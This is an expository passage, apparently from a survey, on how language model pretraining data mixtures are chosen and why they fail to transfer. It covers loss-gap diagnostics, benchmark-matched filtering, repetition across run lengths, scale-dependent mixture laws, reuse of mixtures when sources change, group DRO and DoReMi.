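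Let $\hat w_j$ be the weight of part $j$ of the target, and $S_j$ the training domains that correspond to it. With $w_k$ as the share of training domain $k$, the gap for a model $\theta$ is

$$d_j(\theta)=\hat w_j L_{\text{target}}^{j}(\theta)-\sum_{k\in S_j}w_kL_{\text{train}}^{k}(\theta)$$

When the target consists of the training domains, each domain is compared with itself. When the target is a new domain such as CommonCrawl, its loss is compared with the average loss over all the training domains.

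A raw gap can simply mean that the target text is harder to predict. The diagnostic therefore subtracts the gap of a reference model on the same documents:

$$\Delta=\sum_j\big|d_j(\theta_{\text{baseline}})-d_j(\theta_{\text{reference}})\big|$$

Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.0 on its training text and 3.5 on the target, and the reference model has losses of 2.8 and 3.1 on the same texts. The baseline's gap is 0.5 and the reference model's is 0.3, so $\Delta$ is 0.2.

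The training loss must be measured on text the baseline was trained on. New text from the same domains would not reveal overfitting, since a model that has memorised the Wikipedia pages in its training data does no better on new ones. Here are the values for equal shares at four points in training.

| Setting | After 5% of training | After 10% | After 15% | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching target | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.076 |
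| Held-out target | 0.448 | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.468 |
| Scarce data | 0.041 | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.649 |

The gap for the held-out target appears almost immediately, while the scarce-data gap takes longer because the model must first start repeating text. Even the matching target gives a value above zero, so a value counts as a sign of a gap if it is more than three standard deviations above the average of several baselines trained on data that match the target.

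That threshold is very sensitive. The standard deviation for the matching target was 0.001 halfway through training, so a difference of 0.004 would count as a gap even if correcting it gained almost nothing. The matching value also rose from 0.003 to 0.076 during training, so a developer must compare models at the same checkpoint.

A large $\Delta$ does not guarantee a large gain. Halfway through training, $\Delta$ was higher for scarce data than for the held-out target, but TANDEM reduced the final loss by only 0.09 for scarce data, compared with 0.20 for the held-out target. In the mathematics experiment, however, the two rose together as the researchers gradually replaced OpenWebMath with worked problems in the target. $\Delta$ rose from 0.016 to 0.158, and BLADE's gain over using the whole pool rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points.

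The training pool must also contain data that can reduce the gap. Without C4 or other web text, the diagnostic could still have given a high value for CommonCrawl, but perhaps no mixture would have helped much. The diagnostic can also miss a shift, because two different distributions can produce the same average loss.

The correction for difficulty depends on the reference model, which should be one that was not trained on the baseline's data. The mixture experiments used Pythia-160M, which was trained on the Pile. The Pile also includes arXiv, GitHub, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia text, so some overlap is likely. Finally, the diagnostic needs a sample of the target, so it can't show that a mixture is unsuited to a use that nobody has sampled.

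### Matching the data to benchmarks

Many developers use benchmarks as their sample of the target. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues tested matching training data to benchmarks directly. Their method, BETR, compares 10 million web documents with questions from the chosen benchmarks. A document scores well if it is among the closest matches for any one question. A fast classifier trained on these scores then ranks the full collection, and the developer trains the language model on the top 10 per cent of tokens.

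The researchers first matched data to one benchmark at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens for each benchmark. The table shows accuracy on three of the ten benchmarks. MMLU tests academic knowledge with four-option questions, TriviaQA tests factual recall, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Data matched to | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande |
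|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 25.3% | 69.7% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 48.8% | 65.7% |
| WinoGrande | 27.7% | 21.7% | 72.2% |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9% | 40.4% | 71.0% |

Each model did best on the benchmark its training data was matched to. The model matched to WinoGrande scored barely above guessing on MMLU. Although MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, the model matched to MMLU scored about half as high on TriviaQA as the model matched to TriviaQA itself. Matching the data to all ten benchmarks together avoided the worst failures, but accuracy on each benchmark was somewhat lower than with data matched to that benchmark alone.

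The researchers then trained models in larger runs of 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the ten benchmarks and 39 others. They compared BETR with DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that selects text resembling clear explanations and answers to instructions.

| Training data | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Matched to the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
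| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |

Matching to the ten common benchmarks gained 1.7 points on them over DCLM-Baseline but lost 2.1 points on the tasks left out. A developer who looked only at the ten benchmarks would have chosen this model, even though it scored worst on the other tasks. The ten cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, so even a fairly varied set of benchmarks can be a poor substitute for general use.

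Matching to the 39 benchmarks did not have the same drawback, since the resulting model did slightly better than DCLM-Baseline on the ten it had not targeted. Its score of 46.4 per cent is less informative, because the matching used all the available questions from the 39, including test questions. However, in a separate check on the ten common benchmarks, matching to test questions instead of training questions made almost no difference.

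Matching to a variety of benchmarks seems to matter. Accuracy on the ten benchmarks did not improve as the number of other benchmarks used for matching rose from one to five, but it rose steadily as the researchers added more. In shorter runs, data matched to a trusted source, Wikipedia, gave an average of 55.9 per cent, compared with 56.0 without any filter and 60.9 for data matched to the 39 benchmarks.

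Matching training data to the right target can greatly reduce the compute needed. For the ten common benchmarks, matched data reached the same accuracy as data from existing filters with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute. The reduction relative to unfiltered data ranged from 10.4 times for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to 1.8 times for WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that matching works best when the useful knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. The best share of tokens to keep also rose with compute, from about 3 to 30 per cent over a thousandfold increase. These results are all for English text, and the researchers did not test whether the differences persist after fine-tuning.

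### Old and new web text

A target can also change over time while the sources keep the same names. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages that Common Crawl had collected by May 2013. They then updated the model with each of 113 later crawls, ending in July 2024. Every update used the same number of tokens, some from the newest crawl and the rest spread evenly over all the earlier ones.

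The table shows how the share of old data affected perplexity. Each figure is the model's log perplexity minus that of a model trained on all the crawls together. Lower is better, and 0.10 means a perplexity about 10 per cent higher. Except in the second column, the test text dates from about the same time as the model's newest crawl.

| Share of old data | New web text | Older web text | PyTorch manuals | Stack Overflow | Mathematics answers | NumPy manuals |
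|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.024 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| 30% | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.073 |
| 50% | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| 70% | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.139 | 0.100 | −0.002 | 0.059 |
| 90% | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.171 | 0.104 | −0.008 | 0.045 |

For general web text, about half old data is a reasonable compromise because it prevents most of the forgetting. A larger share adds little protection and makes the model worse on new pages. For PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, adding any old data made the model worse, partly because the earliest crawls predate the library. The same was true for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Mathematics answers and the manuals for NumPy, an older library, benefited from as much old data as the researchers tried.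 Earlier crawls contained more useful text on these subjects, and the model forgot it unless it was repeated in training.

Li and colleagues recommend about half new data, or slightly more, to avoid doing badly on any one subject. A developer who knows that most users will ask about current software should use more new data. Giving every crawl seen so far an equal share was usually a poor choice, and by the last update it gives the newest crawl less than 1 per cent of the tokens. A more elaborate rule, which gave half the tokens to the newest crawl and exponentially less to older groups, was usually worse than using 70 per cent new data and spreading the rest evenly.

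None of these shares of old data prepared the model for text newer than its training data. On later crawls, its score was 0.161 without old data, 0.167 with half and 0.175 with 90 per cent. These differences are small compared with the loss from being out of date, which only newer data can reduce.

Regular updates also took less training data than retraining. The updated model used 440 billion tokens in total, while a series of seven models retrained from scratch used 2.6 times as many. With half old data and a learning rate that fell over successive updates, the updated model did about as well as the retrained ones on old web text and better on new text. The retrained models still did better on NumPy manuals, however, so a good result on general web text did not carry over to every subject.

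### When a training distribution unlike the target does better

Zhang and colleagues choose mixtures on the assumption that a closer match between training and target text gives a lower loss. This is often a good guide, but when data are limited, a small group (as in Rolf's formula) or a harder domain (as in Wang's linear classifier) may need a larger share of the training data than it has in the target. The benefit of this extra share shrinks as the amount of data grows.

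Wang and colleagues also describe a case with concept shift in which the advantage lasts. The training and target inputs have the same distribution, but their labels follow different straight boundaries that cross at an angle $\phi$. A classifier trained on all the data learns the training boundary and misclassifies a fraction $\phi/\pi$ of target inputs. If the developer discards the training examples whose labels conflict with the target boundary, no training data remain in the region between the two boundaries. A maximum-margin classifier then places its boundary in the middle of that region, which halves the error to $\phi/(2\pi)$. For an angle of 36 degrees, the error falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

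The training inputs now match the target less well, but the model is better. However, the developer must know which labels conflict to use this method, and with that knowledge could correct the labels and remove the remaining error as well.

In these examples, a better learning method might remove the need for a mismatch. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions*, shows that matching is not always best, even if the developer can choose the best efficient learner for each training distribution. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

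The proof uses rules that depend on a secret key. Suppose the key and each input are 100 bits long. Without the key, a rule's yes-or-no answers look random, so no efficient learner can predict them noticeably better than by guessing. But on 100 special inputs, the answers are the bits of the key.

If the test inputs are spread evenly over all $2^{100}$ possibilities, a learner who trains on the same distribution will practically never see a special input, and so will have to guess. A learner who trains only on the special inputs will see all of them after about 520 random draws on average, and can then work out the answer to every test input, even though the training distribution doesn't match the test distribution.

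The result depends on limited computing time, because with unlimited time a learner could recover the rule from a moderate number of ordinary examples. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example also relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. The proof shows that matching the training data to the target is not always best, but it doesn't give developers a method for finding a better mixture.

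## When model size, training length or data sources change

Mixture weights can also fail when the test data stay the same. Developers usually tune the weights on small models, short runs and an early version of the data, then keep the same percentages when the model, the run or the data changes. Those percentages may no longer give the lowest loss on the test data.

A change in training conditions is easy to mistake for distribution shift, because in both cases a recipe that used to work starts to give poor test results. Correcting for a shift requires new information about the target, while correcting for a change in training conditions requires new evidence about how the model learns. The loss-gap diagnostic from *Advancement or Acceleration?* rises in both cases, but more slowly when the cause is repeated data.

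### Repetition depends on the length of the run

Suppose a source contains 120 million tokens and gets 20 per cent of a 6-billion-token run. The model reads 1.2 billion tokens from it, or ten passes. In a trial run one sixteenth as long, the same share supplies 75 million tokens, or about 0.6 of a pass. The trial repeats none of the source's tokens, whereas nine-tenths of the tokens drawn from it in the full run are repeats. The trial therefore makes the source look more useful than it will be in the full run.

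Suppose a source of $n$ tokens has a share $h$ of a run of $T$ tokens. If the developer shortens the run by a factor $S$ and cuts the source by the same factor, the number of passes stays the same:

$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S}=\frac{Th}{n}$$

In the example, the trial would use only 7.5 million tokens of the source, and the model would again read them ten times.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. They mixed a small source with FineWeb, a web collection large enough that no run repeated it. The small source was either 117 million tokens of WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles, or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. At each run length, they varied the small source's share in steps of 5 percentage points and measured the loss on unseen text from that source.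 The table gives the best WikiText share for the largest model.

| Length of run | Whole of WikiText available | WikiText cut to match repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 100% | 5% |
| 1/8 | 70% | 5% |
| 1/4 | 30% | 15% |
| 1/2 | 30% | 15% |
| Full (3.74 billion tokens) | 15% | 15% |

A developer who relied on the shortest ordinary run would have set the share 85 percentage points too high. With matched repetition, the error was 10 points. For PubMed, the errors were 70 points with the ordinary run and 15 with matched repetition. Training only on WikiText meant two passes over it in the shortest run, but would have meant 32 in the full run.

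The design helps explain why the first error is so large. The only goal was low loss on text like WikiText, so when the training budget allowed just two passes over WikiText, there was little reason to train on anything else. A broader target would probably give a less extreme result.

Matching repetition did not always help. In the full run, the 30-million-parameter model did best with 75 per cent WikiText, which meant about 24 passes over that dataset. The estimate of the best share from one short run with matched repetition was off by 55 percentage points, compared with 25 points for one without it. Zhou and colleagues explain that a sixteenth of WikiText, about 7 million tokens, is too little text for such a small model to learn from.

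Matching also lost its advantage when the researchers extrapolated from several run lengths. For the largest model on WikiText, predictions from four ordinary lengths were off by 1.4 points, compared with 10.9 for four matched ones. In the table, the best matched share jumps from 5 to 15 per cent and then stops rising, which may explain the larger error, since a line through the early points would overshoot. On PubMed the two methods were effectively tied, with errors of 2.7 and 5.0 points. But testing a mixture at all four lengths takes 94 per cent as many tokens as a full run, compared with 6 per cent for the shortest length alone.

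With three sources, one matched run length was no longer enough to find the best mixture. For a 757-million-parameter model, using one length gave a mixture with 85 per cent web text when the best share was 65 per cent, and a loss of 2.852 instead of 2.770. Two lengths were enough to find the best mixture for that model, but for a 124-million-parameter model it took four to come within 0.002 of the lowest loss.

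A rule of thumb that caps repetition at four passes would also have done well for the largest model. It would limit WikiText to 12.5 per cent of the full run, 2.5 points below the best share, and would set PubMed 7.5 points too low. Both errors are smaller than those from a single matched run. For the 124-million-parameter model, however, the cap would set WikiText 22.5 points too low, compared with a 20-point error from one matched run. The researchers did not test a cap, and their largest model was trained on only about three tokens per parameter, far fewer than usual, so neither method has been shown to work at the scale of a normal training run.

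### Domains improve at different rates

The best shares can change with the length of the run even if the model never repeats a token. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is

$$\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the billions of tokens from two domains. With 2 billion tokens in total, the best split is half and half. With 24 billion it is 8 and 16, so the first domain's share falls to a third. With 320 billion it is 64 and 256, and the share falls to a fifth. The first domain's benefits run out faster, so a longer run should spend more of its budget on the second. A developer who kept equal shares for 320 billion tokens would end up with a removable loss of 0.164 instead of 0.141. If both terms had the same exponent, the best shares would never change.

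AutoScale, a method that Kang and colleagues published in 2025, builds this effect into its formula. In the version that Chen and colleagues adapted for their Olmix experiments, the loss on task $i$ is

$$c_i+\sum_j\big(R\,(A_{ij}+p_j)\big)^{-\alpha_{ij}}$$

where $R$ is the total number of training tokens, $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how quickly more data from that domain lowers the loss. A positive $A_{ij}$ keeps the loss finite when the share is zero. Because the exponents differ, the shares that minimise the formula depend on $R$. The log-linear law has no $R$, so a developer has to fit it again for each run length or extrapolate in some other way. The log-linear law still did better than AutoScale's formula in the Olmix comparison, but all the trial runs there had the same length, which gave AutoScale's formula no chance to show its main advantage.

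Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, add model size to the argument. They assume that all domains share some basic skills and that each also has many rarer skills of its own. A model has room for only a limited number of skills, and it learns each one more precisely the more often it sees it. In a simplified linear model, the loss on domain $i$ is then approximately

$$L_i\approx c_i\,x_i(h,N)^{-b_i}+A_i\,(D\,h_i)^{-a_i}+E_i$$

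Here $N$ is the model size, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $h_i$ is domain $i$'s share of the mixture, and $x_i$ is how many of that domain's skills the model has room for under mixture $h$. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of training removes.

If only the first term mattered, the best mixture would match the target at every model size. The second term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. A longer run shrinks the second term, which moves the best mixture back towards the target. A larger model trained on the same number of tokens shrinks the first term instead and can move the best mixture away from the target. Model size and training length can therefore change the best mixture in opposite directions, so a developer can't tell which way to adjust it just from knowing that a run is "bigger".

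Dai and Zheng fitted the formula to models with 200 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens, then used it to predict the best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. The predicted mixture gave a lower test loss than the one that was best at the small scale. The same happened when they moved from 122 million parameters to a billion, but in that test the predicted mixture only tied with one from a rival formula whose best mixture is the same at every scale. Finding the rival mixture took much more compute because it relied on results from large runs, including some at the final scale. Its success still shows that one mixture can work well across a range of scales if the developer chooses it with large models in view.

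### How the best shares move with model size

In the WikiText experiments, the best mixture also depended on model size. With the same data and full-length run, the best WikiText share was 75 per cent for 30 million parameters, 35 per cent for 124 million, 20 per cent for 345 million, and 15 per cent for both 757 million and 1.17 billion. The larger models needed fewer passes over the small source. In the shortest runs with the whole of WikiText available, all five models did best with at least 90 per cent, so those runs were almost no help in predicting how much the best mixtures would later differ.

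Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, propose a formula for predicting these changes, called CAMEL. Like Dai and Zheng, they treat a model as having a limited capacity that its domains compete for. They noticed that a mixture of mathematics and knowledge data did not benefit evenly from a larger model. Going from a small model to a large one reduced the loss on mathematics by 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, but for knowledge the figure was 4.3. Their formula is

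$$L(r,M)=C+\sum_i\frac{K_i}{\langle t_i,r\rangle^{\alpha_i}\,M^{\beta_i}}$$

where $M$ is the model's size, $r$ is the mixture, and $\langle t_i,r\rangle$ is the amount of some hidden type of content $i$ that the mixture supplies. If the exponents $\beta_i$ differ, a larger model reduces some terms faster than others, and the best mixture changes.

They applied the formula to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses less, more carefully chosen data. All their models were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The trial models had up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active, and the final model had 55 billion, with 1.2 billion active. As model size increased, the predicted best share of knowledge data rose, while the predicted best shares of mathematics and code fell.

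| How the mixture was chosen | Average score of the 55-billion model |
|---|---|
| By hand, from recipes tried on the large model itself | 0.496 |
| On small models, then used unchanged | 0.514 |
| With the log-linear law, extrapolated | 0.519 |
| With CAMEL | 0.532 |

Using the small-model mixture unchanged kept half of CAMEL's gain over the hand-chosen recipe. Some of the other half may be due to CAMEL's search method, because the small-model mixture was found with a different method.

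As models grew, the best share of a small, trusted source fell in one study, while the best share of knowledge data rose in the other. These results therefore do not support a simple rule such as giving larger models more high-quality data. Repetition may explain part of the difference, since the WikiText models were trained on the same source many times.

### Evidence that mixtures transfer

In other experiments, a mixture chosen at one model size worked well at another. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, trained separate copies of one model on mathematics, code, instruction data, and web and other text. To save compute, they approximated a model trained on each candidate mixture by averaging the copies' parameters in the corresponding proportions. They used the best-performing proportions as the mixture weights.

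This mixture averaged 58.4 per cent across the benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter model after 200 billion tokens of mid-training. A mixture that the company's data team tuned by hand averaged 57.9 per cent, and one with shares proportional to the size of each source averaged 54.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues then used the same mixture unchanged on a 16-billion-parameter model, where it again beat the hand-tuned one. A new search halfway through training produced nearly the same mixture, which suggests that the best shares changed little during the run.

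This is weaker evidence for transfer across sizes than it appears, because the larger model has more total capacity but both models use 1.4 billion parameters for each token. The team also did not search for the best mixture on the 16-billion model, so the mixture that transferred was good but may not have been the best. The method's reported rank correlation of 0.92 compares averaged models with trained ones and does not measure agreement between small models and large ones.

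In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the model, the amount of data and the data pool together. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model 512 times, each time on 100,000 examples, and recorded how difficult, complex and well written each pool of examples was. From these records they predicted a mixture for a pool of 800,000 examples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it. On the benchmarks that had guided the search, this model averaged 62.3 per cent, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. It beat equal shares by 10.8 points on coding and 7.5 on safety but did slightly worse on the other four abilities. On benchmarks not used in the search, equal shares did better, at 49.6 per cent against 48.0.

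Describing the pool seems to have helped only a little. A simpler version that ignored the description scored 61.3 per cent on the first set of benchmarks, so most of the gain over equal shares did not depend on information about how the new pool differed from the old ones.

Chameleon, a 2025 method by Xie and colleagues, is meant to make transfer to new data even easier. It computes mixture weights from learned numerical representations of the domains, so according to Chen and colleagues, a developer can add a domain and compute its weight without training new proxy models.

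### Why ranking is easier than finding the best mixture

Data mixtures often rank in nearly the same order on small proxy models as on much larger models, as in the Olmix and RegMix experiments. The best mixture can still change with scale, because a high rank correlation mostly shows that results from small models separate good mixtures from bad ones.

Suppose a developer uses a small model to rank ten mixtures. The ranking puts the third-best mixture first, the best second and the second-best third, and places the other seven correctly. The rank correlation is still 0.96, but the developer would choose the wrong mixture. Random trial mixtures usually include many that are clearly poor, which raise the correlation but don't help anyone choose among the good ones. Errors in the fitted formula can then distort the search for an untested mixture, which is why Olmix needs its penalty.

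Missing the best shares does not always raise the loss much. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model in the WikiText experiments, the loss with 20 per cent WikiText was not significantly higher than with the best share of 15 per cent. A mixture can also be some way from the best and still beat a hand-tuned recipe, and the *MergeMix* transfer test required only that it beat the recipe.

Even the ranking of mixtures can fail when the candidates are fairly close. In the three-source experiments, Zhou and colleagues tested four of the same mixtures on the 124-million-parameter model, both in the full run and in a run one eighth as long. The mixtures contained 50, 60, 65 or 75 per cent web text, with the rest split equally between WikiText and PubMed.

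| Share of web text | Loss, one-eighth run with matched repetition | Loss, full run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.535 | 2.921 |
| 60% | 3.384 | 2.942 |
| 65% | 3.343 | 2.956 |
| 75% | 3.330 | 3.013 |

The order is exactly reversed, even though the short runs had the right amount of repetition. The smaller sample of WikiText and PubMed had too little variety, so the model did better with more web text.

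Small runs are therefore better for ruling out poor mixtures than for setting each source's share to within a few percentage points. If the budget allows, a few larger runs can show how the best shares change with scale. Li and colleagues compared ways to divide a fixed budget among trial models of different sizes. Their predictions were most accurate when they ran most trials at the smallest and largest sizes and few in between.

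### Reusing a mixture when the sources change

Data sources also change during model development, as teams add datasets, drop weak ones, clean up others and split large ones into topics. Restarting the search after every change takes a lot of compute, because the number of proxy runs grows with the number of domains.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the ratios among unchanged domains fixed, so that these domains form one bundle, and searching only for the bundle's share and the shares of the new or altered domains. Suppose the old mixture is 50 per cent web text, 30 per cent scientific papers and 20 per cent code, and the developer adds mathematics. If the new search sets the bundle's share at 80 per cent and mathematics at 20, the final mixture is 40 per cent web text, 24 per cent papers, 16 per cent code and 20 per cent mathematics. The search has two unknown shares instead of four.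 The reduction is larger when there are many domains. By the rule of $3(m+1)$ runs, adding 15 programming languages to 24 web topics would take 120 runs from scratch and 51 with the bundle.

They tested this on five successive changes modelled on the development of a real language model:

1. They started with 24 topics of web text and added code in 15 programming languages.
2. They added six more sources, including arXiv papers, Wikipedia and scientific PDFs.
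3. They reformatted the tables and references in the PDFs.
4. They removed AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical code.
5. They split the PDFs into 21 topics, which brought the total to 64 domains.

After the last change, the researchers trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and compared their average scores, in bits per byte, with those of a model trained on data drawn from each source in proportion to the source's size.

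| Method | Proxy runs over all five changes | Improvement over shares by size |
|---|---|---|
| Full search after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Keep the ratios of all unchanged domains | 216 | 11.6% |
| Keep most of these ratios | 272 | 12.0% |
| Keep the old proxy runs and add new ones | 268 | 11.4% |
| Full search with a small budget | Similar to the three methods above | 10.8% |

Keeping the old ratios retained 95 per cent of the gain from a full search while using 74 per cent fewer proxy runs. It also did better than a search from scratch with a similar number of runs, because it used those few runs to estimate far fewer unknown shares. The best mixture from the "keep most" method needed about a third of the training steps to match the final score of a mixture with shares set by data size.

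### When reuse fails

Old ratios become less suitable when the new data should take a large share of the mixture, or when they help with the same tasks as the old data. Both conditions held when the team added code. Software development, one of the 24 web topics, had received a large share when it was the main source of text about programming. Adding code greatly changed the best share for that topic but had little effect on the ratios among the other topics. Searching again for the software topic's share along with those of the programming languages brought the result closer to that of a full search. The "keep most" method uses this idea, but the team has no general procedure for deciding which old domains to include in the new search.

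Chen and colleagues prove a bound that combines these effects. If the log-linear law holds, the extra loss from reuse is at most proportional to

$$\kappa\,\lVert\tilde p-q^*\rVert$$

where $\tilde p$ is the old set of ratios, $q^*$ is the best set for the same domains after the change, and $\kappa$ is large when the reused and recomputed domains affect the same tasks. When the team deliberately froze worse ratios, the final models got worse too. Reuse therefore preserves the mistakes in an old mixture along with what was right about it.

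The planned length of the run also matters because the team limited each domain to four passes. A small new source could therefore take a smaller share of a 6-trillion-token run than of a 1-trillion-token one, so the old ratios stayed closer to the best ones in the longer run. But a cap can also restrict the bundle. If one small domain makes up 10 per cent of the bundle and can supply at most 5 per cent of the run, the whole bundle cannot exceed 50 per cent, however useful its other domains are. The developer then has to take the small domain out and set its share separately.

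## Replacing a fixed mixture

How to replace a mixture that no longer suits its target depends mainly on what the developer knows about that target. Some developers know only which groups could appear in it. Others know the tasks but not their proportions, or see only users' ratings. Even when the target is known, the most useful data may change as the model learns.

### When only the possible groups are known

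A developer who cannot predict the target's proportions can prepare for the worst ones. Group DRO, in the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed for neural networks, trains a model to minimise the loss of its worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on group $g$, and $q$ is any set of group shares that sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst group's loss is therefore an upper limit on the loss for any mix of those groups, but not for a group missing from training.

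Training alternates between the weights and the model. Each step first raises the weights of groups with high loss,

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_gL_g$. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. With $\eta=1$, the exponentials are 1.22, 1.65 and 2.72, so the new weights are 0.219, 0.295 and 0.486. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would raise the third group's weight to 0.637. Normally the model now learns more from the third group, and that group's weight stops growing once its loss is no higher than the others.

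Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and with a common heuristic that weights each group's examples by one over the group's size, so that all groups count equally. In their Waterbirds dataset, only 56 of 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird against a land background. The CelebA task is to predict hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually, but not always, signal a contradiction.

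| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, heuristic weights | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

A group's size does not show how hard the group is to learn. The heuristic did almost as well as group DRO on Waterbirds but worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where it seems to have put too much weight on the rarest group and too little on the others.

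For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, some fixed set of weights always gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the worst-case problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

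Group DRO also needs strong regularisation or early stopping, because its weights, like fixed ones, have little effect on a network that fits every training example. With ordinary settings, ERM and group DRO both had 41.1 per cent accuracy on CelebA's worst group. With a much stronger L2 penalty, group DRO's accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent, while ERM's fell to 37.8.

The method adds less than 5 per cent to training time, but every training example needs a group label. It also helps little when the target contains new groups, as in most of the WILDS datasets.

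### Noisy and unlearnable groups

Worst-case training relies on accurate losses. If one measured loss in the three-group example were 3 units too high, the error would multiply that group's weight relative to the others by $e^3$, or about 20. Later updates would correct this only after the other groups' losses had exceeded that group's by a total of 3 units.

In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. They measured each domain's loss on only a few answers per step. The worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps, and in more than half of the steps without a loss spike, the gap between the two worst domains was smaller than the noise. At one point the loss on code briefly rose to about 30 times its usual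 level. The weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, though code was no longer the worst domain.

One method limits each reading to a range around the recent median and recomputes the weights from current evidence at every update, so an old spike cannot keep affecting them. It also compares each domain's current loss with its own lowest earlier loss, since losses in different domains are not on the same scale. The resulting model ranked first on most of the six benchmarks.

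A domain can also have a high loss because no model can predict it well. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example from robot training. Domain A consists mostly of noisy demonstrations, and no model can get its loss below 0.90. Domain B has a loss of 0.60 that could fall to 0.20. Group DRO keeps increasing the weight on A, even though training on it achieves nothing.

The usual solution subtracts the loss of a reference model, an ordinary model trained beforehand, from the current model's loss. If the reference has a loss of 0.90 on A and 0.50 on B, the excess losses are 0 and 0.10, and the weight moves to B. When Sima and colleagues removed the reference model from their method, the robots' average success rate fell by 3.8 per cent and the rate in the worst domain fell by 14.3 per cent. They also had to add a term that favours even weights, because without it the weights concentrated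 on a few noisy domains.

### DoReMi and its later record

Excess loss became well known through Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, who used group DRO to find mixture weights for language models. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as shares by size.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using excess loss over the reference in place of raw loss. Average the domain weights over all training steps.
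3. Discard both small models and train the full-size model on a fixed mixture with those average weights.

The second step counts a token's excess loss as zero if the proxy predicts it better than the reference does. It also mixes a small equal share into every domain's weight, so no weight reaches zero. The method needs no information about later tasks.

In 2023, Xie and colleagues used two models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of the Pile's 22 domains for an 8-billion-parameter model. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the Pile's hand-chosen weights, and it reached the accuracy those weights gave in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8 per cent as much compute as training the large one. The method raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web text, from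 11 to 61 per cent and cut arXiv papers from 11 per cent to under 1, yet perplexity improved on every domain.

In the same paper, DoReMi's weights changed with the size of the proxy model. With a billion-parameter proxy, the largest increase went to a different web collection than with the small proxy. The final model also improved less, with an average log perplexity of 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the small proxy's mixture and 1.64 for the hand-chosen one. The larger proxy was a worse model than one trained normally, so Xie and colleagues suspect that group DRO works less well at that size.

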